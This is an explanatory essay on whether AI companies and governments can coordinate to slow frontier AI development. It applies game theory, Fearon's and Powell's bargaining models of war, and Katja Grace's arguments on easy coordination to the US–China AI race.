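# Cooperation between AI developers and states, and whether AI can help them achieve it

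## What cooperation over advanced AI means

Cooperation over advanced AI is the effort by companies and governments to reach and keep agreements about how to build and use the most capable AI systems. The few companies at the front of the field, usually called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The American and Chinese governments matter most because nearly all of these companies answer to one or the other. Other states have less to bargain with, though some make equipment that the chip industry depends on, and a serious accident would affect all of them.

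The parties to an agreement might settle on a pace of development, for instance by holding off on a stronger model until safety methods catch up. They might let outsiders test a model before its release, or tell each other when a model has done something dangerous. They might also share the gains, so that a country that holds back still gets the medicines and income from AI. Some of these commitments are much harder to make than others. A company that reports an incident may face embarrassment and a lawsuit, while one that slows down may lose its lead.

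The time the parties have to arrange any of this depends on how fast AI advances, and new evidence in November 2026 suggested that they have less of it than most forecasters had assumed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate is imprecise, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated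 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the worry is about the trend rather than those models. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will have automated researchers that it would rather keep than the world's best human team working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so these forecasts are not independent evidence.

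### Two games

In September 2026, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic itself was speeding up, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, and expected to lose by slowing down alone, would do the same, so this doesn't by itself show hypocrisy. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described how such pressure works in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. He said that a new technology only opens a door, but military and economic competition then forces everyone through it, because groups that don't adopt the technology risk losing their resources to those that do.

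In a cooperation problem, some outcome would leave every party better off, but the parties do not reach it on their own. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives it the payoffs below, with A's payoff listed first. "Hold back" stands for cooperating and "race" for defecting.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
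| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is one point better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Trust does not help, because a developer that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

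The stag hunt is kinder. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone comes home with nothing, and either can settle for a hare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, use these numbers:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| A hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Now the best reply to cooperation is cooperation, but cooperating is risky because the other side may not. If A thinks that B will go for the stag with probability *p*, then joining in is worth *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds about 0.55. Two hunters who both want the stag can still end up with hares because neither is sure enough that the other will go for it.

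Which of these games AI developers play may depend on how much harm they expect from racing, as a small change to the first table shows. Suppose that racing by either developer risks a disaster that would hit both, and that this risk lowers each one's expected payoff by *c* points. Every payoff outside the top-left cell then falls by *c*. If *c* is greater than 1, the best reply to restraint is restraint, because 4 − *c* is less than 3. The best reply to racing is still to race, because 1 − *c* is more than −*c*. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and a developer should hold back if it believes the other will do so with a probability above 1/*c*, which is one half if *c* is 2 and one quarter if *c* is 4.

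The arithmetic assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two, which may be wrong. Still, it shows where much of the disagreement about whether coordination can work comes from. People who expect advanced AI to go badly by default see a stag hunt, while people who think the danger is small see a prisoner's dilemma. A single doubter can also prevent coordination. If A puts *c* at 4 and B puts it at one half, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too.

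### Easy coordination and the hard problem

In some cases nobody gains by breaking an agreement once it exists. Drivers who have settled on the left side of the road have no reason to switch to the right. A common format for incident reports would probably work the same way between AI companies. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers, one of whom wants to work on a particular problem while the other will happily work on either as long as they work together. If the second does not know what the first prefers, they may choose different problems, but the first could easily prevent this by stating a preference. In a stag hunt, too, neither hunter wants to desert once both are after the stag, although each needs more confidence in the other to begin.

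A cooperation problem is hard when each party could gain by breaking the agreement and no outside authority can enforce it. Two companies in the same country may face a prisoner's dilemma, but a regulator can fine the one that cheats, which reduces the gain from cheating. No authority can do this to the United States and China. Each side therefore lacks a way to make a promise the other can trust, because it could gain by breaking that promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

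Parties who want nearly the same thing can still fall into such a trap. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that each supply one part of a service and choose its quality on a scale from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole, plus a bonus of 4 for whichever chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. One of them can get 10 by dropping to 6, and the other then does better by dropping to 5. The same incentive exists at every level above 0, so the only stable outcome is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Developers are in much the same position if their common safety depends on the most careless among them and each gains a little from being the most careless. The result of zero quality does assume that the players choose once, at the same time, and follow the reasoning to its end.

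The usual way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to play it repeatedly. Suppose the game above repeats forever, and each player values the next round at a fraction γ of the present one. Each follows the rule of holding back until the other races, then racing forever. If both keep to the rule, each gets 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who cheats gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if γ is at least one third, which is a low threshold for companies and states that expect to deal with each other for decades.

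Conitzer and Oesterheld stress that repetition has limits. Some games happen only once, and they give nuclear war as an example. They also describe a model of players on a social network in which, as conditions worsen, cooperation at some point collapses from everyone to no one instead of fading gradually. The first limit is more worrying for AI. A developer that expects one burst of automated research to give it a permanent lead has little reason to care about later rounds, so its γ is close to zero. The November forecasts are therefore relevant to the incentive to keep an agreement as well as the time left to write one.

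### Seeing whether the other side has kept its word

A threat to race if the other side races is useless to a party that cannot tell what the other side is doing. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate its role with nuclear disarmament. Two nuclear powers may both prefer a world with fewer warheads, but neither wants to dismantle most of its own before the other has begun. So they take turns, and each confirms the other's last step before taking its next. The steps must be scheduled so that neither side ever gains by stopping. Sometimes no such schedule exists, and determining whether one does is, in general, computationally intractable.

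Verification can be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, where the parties lack only confidence that the others will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification reveals cheating, but someone still has to respond in a way that makes cheating not worth it.

Checks also risk exposing confidential information about the party being checked. Anthropic invited METR in, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If there were a treaty on AI, its inspectors would want to see much the same material.

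### The field of cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the research field that studies how AI can help people, organisations and AI systems solve cooperation problems. Parts of it are decades old, but Dafoe and colleagues named the field and set out a research programme in a paper finished in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They argued that AI research had focused too much on chess, Go, two-player poker and other games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which leaves nothing to cooperate about. They checked this by counting citations. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10–15% of the citations to work on interacting agents went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. A commentary in *Nature* followed in 2021. GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe founded, says on its web page *Open Problems in Cooperative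 AI* that the paper also led to a $15 million foundation for work on these problems.

The paper sorts the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings, and the games above show why one ability is often not enough. The first is understanding: knowing what the other party wants, believes and can do. The two researchers lacked only this. Players in a stag hunt can know each other's payoffs perfectly and still go wrong, so they also need the second ability, communication. If a hunter announces "stag" and the partner believes it, the hunter has every reason to go for the stag. The same announcement is worthless in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who means to race would also like the other to hold back. The third ability, commitment, helps there, in particular a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does. The fourth heading is institutions, by which the paper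 means rules and norms of every kind, from traffic conventions to courts. Institutions can supply the other three abilities or change the payoffs themselves. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of the subject.

The field covers cooperation between people, between people and AI systems, and between AI systems. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he sees this as a portfolio of bets. An agreement on AI between Washington and Beijing would be cooperation between people, at least at first, with AI helping the negotiators. The other two kinds become more important as officials and companies hand parts of the work to AI.

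Cooperative AI differs from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its owner intends. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, with a human in charge and a machine below, while cooperation is "horizontal", among parties whose wishes all count. Solving alignment would not solve cooperation, because an American system and a Chinese one could each be perfectly aligned with its owner while the owners remained in a race.

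### Skill is not friendliness

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe distinguishes a friendly disposition from cooperative skill, which is the ability to find and keep agreements that benefit all parties. Today's chatbots are polite and eager to help, but this does not show that they have cooperative skill. A generous negotiator who gives away whatever the other side asks for lacks this skill, and so does a stubborn one who misses a trade that both sides would have liked.

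Repeated prisoner's dilemmas show the difference. A player who holds back in every round, whatever the other player does, gets 0 each time against an opponent who always races. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it is nice and forgiving, but also quick to retaliate and easy to understand. Cooperation with it is stable partly because it is ready to retaliate.

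Dafoe also doubts that the friendliness would last. Someone who sends an AI system to negotiate for them wants it to be loyal to them, not kind to the other side. Competition should therefore favour loyal systems over benevolent ones, so the hope must be that loyal systems will be skilled enough to find deals that suit both their owners. Such deals can still be bad for others, as when companies cooperate to fix prices. Dafoe considered it an open question how much of this skill existing systems had, because they mostly served one user at a time and few people had yet used them on problems between parties.

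## Why parties that would gain from a deal fail to make one

Political scientists have studied this question mostly by looking at war. Since wars are costly, two states that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to settle on roughly that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states so often fail to do this even when their leaders are rational and count the costs. He thought most of the usual answers, such as the lack of a world government or an attacker's hope of gain, may explain why a state would consider fighting, but not what stops it from getting a better result by negotiating.

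His framework applies to any harmful or wasteful contest. A contest over AI could be a war, or a race in which both sides spend heavily and neglect safety.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 200. If they contest it, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side pays 10 whatever happens. A then expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110, and B expects 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70. These add up to 180, so the contest wastes 20. Any split that gives B between 70 and 90 is better for both than the contest. These splits are the bargaining range, the set of settlements that every party prefers to no agreement.

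Fearon proved that a range like this always exists if both sides agree on the odds, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize finely. In the example, the width of the range equals the total value the contest would destroy, so a more destructive contest leaves more room for a deal.

Costs widen this range only if the decision-makers feel them. If the leaders on each side felt only 1 of the 10 points of cost, the range would shrink from 20 points to 2. Fearon deliberately set aside the case of leaders who profit from a war while others suffer in it, but AI companies may be close to that case, because people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a serious accident.

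### Secrets and bluffs

If B overrates itself and also puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, both sides hold out for 110 of a prize worth 200, so no deal can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so their disagreement must come from private information, meaning facts that one side has and the other lacks. Both would gain by pooling those facts, but he argues that they don't because each side can also gain by lying.

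Suppose A knows the odds but not whether a contest would cost B 10 or 40. B would hold out for 70 if its cost is 10 but settle for 40 if its cost is 40. If A offers 70, it gets 130 for certain. If A offers 40, it gets 160 if B accepts and 110 if B fights. The lower offer is better for A on average if A thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B's cost is 40, and A will then knowingly risk a contest. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is 10, because it would say the same if its cost were 40.

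In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little in Berlin.

Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe a mere claim, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. An AI developer with a strong unreleased model has the same difficulty persuading rivals that it is ahead, since convincing proof may show them how to catch up.

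*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. One side might also not know that the other had already compromised its systems in a secret cyberattack. Both sides might therefore go to war expecting to win.

Openness would solve only part of this problem. Fearon distinguishes secrecy from the difficulty of judging a complicated matter, and he suspected that the difficulty might matter more in disputes about relative strength. If secrecy were the main problem, leaders who saw an opponent stand firm should have concluded that it was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this. AI seems at least as hard to judge as an army. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up.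 If both governments trusted an AI mediator with their secrets, they might still disagree about who was ahead.

Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. She concludes that faster development could make relations between states more stable. This argument would be strong if uncertainty were the only obstacle to a deal, but two sides that know everything about each other can still fail to reach one.

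### When power shifts

Suppose the prize is again 200 and nothing is hidden, but A and B can divide only 10 of it today and the other 190 later, when A's chance of winning a contest will have risen to 0.9. If B contests the whole prize now, it expects 70, as before. If B waits, A can expect 0.9 × 190 − 10 = 161 from contesting what remains, and will accept no less. That leaves at most 29 for B. Even if A gives B all of today's 10, B can expect at most 39 by waiting, so it prefers to contest now.

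A ends up with 110 and B with 70. A binding promise that B would get 80 in total would have left each of them 10 better off. A would willingly make that promise today, but both know that A will have no reason to keep it.

Fearon points out that B's lack of trust in such cases does not come from doubts about A's character, since B understands A perfectly. B can also have reason to fight without fearing a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept is bad enough. A government that is behind in AI could thus be alarmed without believing that the leading state plans any conquest, if it expects worse terms on trade, territory and everything else once the gap has grown. German leaders in 1914 had a similar fear of Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised restraint toward Austria in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon does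 not think this fear alone caused the First World War, though it made Berlin more willing to risk a war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down if the rising side's power, measured by what it can secure by fighting, grows by more from one period to the next than a contest would waste. In the example, A can secure 110 now and 161 later, a rise of 51, while the contest wastes only 20. A deal would still have been possible if A's chance of winning had risen from 0.6 to 0.73, but not if it had risen to 0.75.

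The speed of the change is therefore crucial. If A gained strength slowly, B could accept a fair split in each round, because it would be nearly as strong in the next and could still fight if A demanded too much. If A gained strength suddenly, B could no longer count on being able to fight later.

### Is commitment the deeper cause?

Fearon also considered whether deals fail because the parties cannot divide what they both want. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for instance, the immediate dispute was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. He found this explanation logically sound but rarely convincing, because states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on another issue.

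Powell showed that two parties can make a deal even over a truly indivisible prize. A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6. A would then expect 120 and B 80, which is 10 more than each expects from fighting. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, imagines replacing the lottery with a war simulator that both sides trust. Under either scheme the loser might fight anyway, so the underlying obstacle is again commitment.

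Powell also treats the advantage of striking first as a sudden shift in power, because a side that holds fire gives the other the chance to strike first. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat doesn't help them, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

His argument about private information is less complete. He argues that it cannot explain long wars, because each side knows the other well after a few years of fighting, and 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also points to 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. These are good reasons to doubt that private information fully explains war, but they don't show that it is a form of the commitment problem. Powell treats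 the two as separate problems and expects many real conflicts to involve both. He also thinks Hitler would probably not have forced the crisis over Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm, so better information could at least have delayed the war.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that Powell's theory explains why a declining state starts a war but not how fighting could solve the problem without destroying one side. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, doubts that any such theory can predict when a particular war will break out. He considers Fearon's conditions necessary but not sufficient, which leaves the outbreak of a given war partly to chance. For AI, too, these models can show what makes a deal harder to reach, but they cannot predict that Washington and Beijing will fail to reach one.

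More openness helps when each side overrates its chances, but it may do harm when power is shifting, because a state that sees how fast it is falling behind has a stronger reason to act early.

### The all-or-nothing prize

The goods that AI produces, such as income and medicines, are easy to share. Yet many people describe the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, as a contest that only one side can win. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report saying that the only country with such a system "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". If the prize is all or nothing, the reason is again the one Powell gives, that nobody could make the winner share.

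A prize like this can also weaken the fear of disaster as a reason for restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike does 10 units of harm to the attacker and has an even chance of disabling the enemy's arsenal and winning the prize. If it fails, the enemy's retaliation does another 100. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of harm, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020, so a worse disaster makes both sides more cautious. In the paper's AGI race, a side that waits is in just as much danger from its rival's system as it would be from its own. The expected harm from disaster is therefore the same whether it races or waits, and doesn't affect its choice.

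Like the earlier arithmetic on racing, this assumes that a second reckless project adds no danger. If a second project does add danger, fear of disaster again becomes a reason to hold back.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the winner would take everything. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", because the loser could still destroy it. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in a later essay on AGI, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. But a government that believes the winner would take everything will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

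### Fast progress and the security dilemma

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to an American lead in AI. A small lead could compound if better AI helps to build still better AI, and rivals might fear that the United States would eventually use its advantage to end their existence as independent countries. They would have trouble believing an American promise not to do so. A government's behavior while others can resist it is weak evidence of what it would do once they cannot, and a financial penalty that looks huge today could look trivial after an economic boom. Leaders are also replaced, and great power may change the motives of those who remain. Fearon's commitment problem arises even when a rising state's motives are fixed and well known, so doubts about future motives add to it.

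Rapid progress makes this worse in two ways. More power can shift between rounds of talks, because diplomats still work at their old pace. More of what the parties are bargaining over also lies in the future, so they can't hand it over yet. In the worked example, if 45 of the 200 had been available to divide today, A could have bought B off by giving B all 45. Only 10 was available, so A couldn't offer enough.

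A deal is easier to reach, however, when a contest would do more damage. If a contest did 26 in damage to each side instead of 10, B would expect 54 from fighting now and could get as much as 55 by waiting, so a deal would be possible even without a binding promise. Faster progress may well make a contest more damaging, which gives some reason for hope. There is less reason for hope if A's lead would also mean that a later contest did A almost no damage. Fighting today would then have to do at least 51 in damage to B before waiting made sense.

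Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state that was falling behind would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of tension. Patell and Guest add that rivals may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, and how long it would last. Given that uncertainty, partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack.

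A more likely response to falling behind is to speed up. When a state tries to make itself safer, it often makes other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Fearon accepts that the dilemma may well foster arms races, but he does not think it explains war, because frightened states can still negotiate. With AI, though, much of the harm comes from the arms race itself, which pushes developers to take risks that endanger everyone.

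AI programmes also make intentions hard to read, because an effort to avoid falling behind can look just like an attempt to dominate. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), states that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but they fear that American policy could provoke it to do so.

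An arms race can also lead to war without any shift in power. Powell shows that a state may prefer one war to the endless expense of deterring a rival. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A country that had to match its rival's spending on AI every year might also come to prefer war.

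### What an enforcer would have to do

Suppose that, in the example of shifting power, A has promised B 80, with 10 now and 70 later. When the 70 is due, A can keep its word and have 120. But B would by then expect only 9 from a contest, so A could instead offer B 9 and keep 181. To deter this, an enforcer would have to penalise A by more than 61 for breaking its promise, and do so when A was at its strongest. It would also need to notice the breach, outlast changes of government and resist any attempt by A to capture or disable it. B would have to trust the enforcer enough to give up its own best chance to fight, and A would have to trust the enforcer not to favour B.

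Some researchers hope that AI systems could eventually fill this role. Until something does, the rising side can try to reduce the shift in power. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, so that nobody had a reason to attack. A country with a lead in AI could similarly share chips or models with countries behind it.

Such gifts can create the same problem in reverse. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. Powell's analysis suggests that a series of small transfers is safer than a single large one, as long as no step abruptly changes the balance of power. That condition may be hard to meet with AI if a single model makes it possible to automate AI research.

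## The case that coordination is easier than it looks

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, thinks people have mostly assumed that coordination on AI is hopeless without checking. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about AI had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed not building a dangerous one as too ambitious. In the short piece *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked what exactly makes coordination difficult.

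### Few actors, and able ones

Grace points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are all racing to build AI while saying that it poses a huge risk to humanity. They are rich and powerful, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She suggests that if the four talked it over and decided on a mutual pause, it would happen. In 2022 she guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

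Events have since tested part of that guess. On a Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Agreement in principle was therefore easy, but an endorsement requires little of a company, and Anthropic was still speeding up in October.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, objects that the number of actors will grow. In a passage that Grace quotes, he predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already closing the gap with the leaders. Grace replies that even a year or two would be worth having, because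 safety researchers would use the time and politics can change quickly. Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to think that a deal among a few companies wouldn't stay useful for long, but it doesn't show that they couldn't make one.

### What the fear is worth

Many people close to the technology say they are frightened. Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers, and nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from highly capable AI (Time, 2023). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

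There are reasons to discount some of this. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would suit Anthropic. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. The July statement is also modest. The Decoder notes that its signers asked for the ability to brake if necessary but did not call for a pause.

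A more serious objection is that even sincere fear may not lead to restraint. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in a race could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They add that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10% may still conclude that racing is the better bet, and whether they are wrong depends on the arithmetic below.

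### Technologies that societies have held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down or declined for safety or ethical reasons. She is answering Steven Byrnes, another researcher she quotes, who thinks that regulators could never slow AI because everyone likes jobs and cures for diseases. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some early genetic engineering and then wrote rules for it at the Asilomar conference. Human cloning and the genetic modification of babies are perhaps her best examples. Many countries have avoided both without any explicit agreement, even though the technologies might have made them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

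She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Coordination also does not always need a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because they don't want to, and even people who find Victorian dress beautiful rarely wear it in the street, because it would be strange. Grace argues that if AI were bad enough for whoever built it, good information might provide most of the restraint needed, and social disapproval could provide some of the rest.

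These precedents are good evidence against the idea that the world must build whatever it can, but weaker evidence about a race for power. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, and the vaccine ban hurt patients most, not governments afraid of a rival. Nuclear weapons did promise a quick military advantage, and the great powers built them. Governments later limited their spread, which Grace rightly calls impressive, but by then several states already had them.

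### Has anyone asked China?

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Grace had responded to this kind of argument in 2022. She argued that if only China is keeping the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to accept. She suggested that somebody could explain this to people in China. When she wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia for a survey, perhaps a hundred replied, and she found dealing with them much like dealing with Americans. In a 2026 post, she asks whether the problem is that none of the chief executives has the phone number of China's leader.

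She is right that we can't assume Beijing would refuse when no one has tested it. Supporters of racing can point to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but we can't infer from a company's plans how Beijing would answer a serious offer.

A better objection is that China could share America's fears and still have good reason to refuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race, with a 15% chance of disaster if they win, or pause to work on safety. A pause only delays the contest, so the state in front will probably still win. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a disaster is worth −*C* to both states. Under the paper's formulas, with low technical uncertainty, two evenly matched states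 would each keep to a mutual pause if *C* is at least 1.6. If one state is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning when both pause, it will keep to the pause if *C* is at least 0.4, but the laggard will do so only if *C* is at least 2.8. So if both states put *C* at 2, the leader would keep to the pause and the laggard would break it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that falling behind in a repeated game drove players toward unsafe choices. The model of Roussel and colleagues suggests that sharing the benefits could help. If the loser of a safe race would still get 30% of them, the laggard's threshold falls from 2.8 to about 1.7. An American offer to pause together might therefore fail unless it also included a share of the benefits.

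### How much risk makes racing a mistake

Grace argues against the arms-race picture with three simple games. In the first, building weapons uses up 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes all of the other side's 10 units. Each side should therefore build, regardless of what the other does. In the second, if either side builds, it destroys everything, so neither should build. In the third, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A side that builds alone expects to lose 1 unit, a side that lets the other build alone expects to lose 10, and if both build, each expects to lose 6. Each side should therefore do what the other does, as in a stag hunt.

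Another example, with invented numbers, shows how the risk of catastrophe can turn one game into another. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. If both are careful, each gets half, but there is a 5% risk of a catastrophe in which everyone loses everything, so each developer's expected value is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. If one races while the other is careful, the racer gets 0.9 of the prize and the careful developer gets 0.1, provided no catastrophe occurs. If the racer causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, its expected value is 0.9(1 − *r*), which is higher than 0.475 only if *r* is below about 47%.

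Above 47%, the game depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Suppose that if both developers race, each independently has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − *r*)². A developer left behind expects 0.1(1 − *r*), which is worse as long as *r* is below 80%. Between 47% and 80%, the game is therefore a stag hunt. The last column below shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will be careful before it should be careful too.

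| Risk from one racer | Both careful | Racing alone | Left behind | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.475 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.32 | None is enough |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 60% | 0.475 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 26% |

The 47% threshold in the example is based on counting a catastrophe as no worse than winning none of the prize. Someone who expects extinction would count it as far worse. If each side loses 1 in a catastrophe on top of the prize, the threshold falls to 25%, and if each loses 5, it falls to 11%. This helps Grace's argument, because few of the people who fear AI put the risk anywhere near 47%, but an estimate like Hubinger's is nearly high enough to meet the lower threshold.

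The threshold also depends on the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the usual argument for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, but they think it overstates the winner's gain and leaves out how racing provokes rivals to race. If a lone racer could keep only 60% of the prize because others soon caught up, racing against a careful rival would be worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe were below 21%, even with no extra penalty for the catastrophe itself.

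In a model Grace built, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is racing as fast as it can. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because half of one side's safety work also protects the other, and a safer victory for the rival is worth more than a chance of winning recklessly. Grace claims only that the right choice is much less obvious than talk of an arms race suggests, not that the model is very good.

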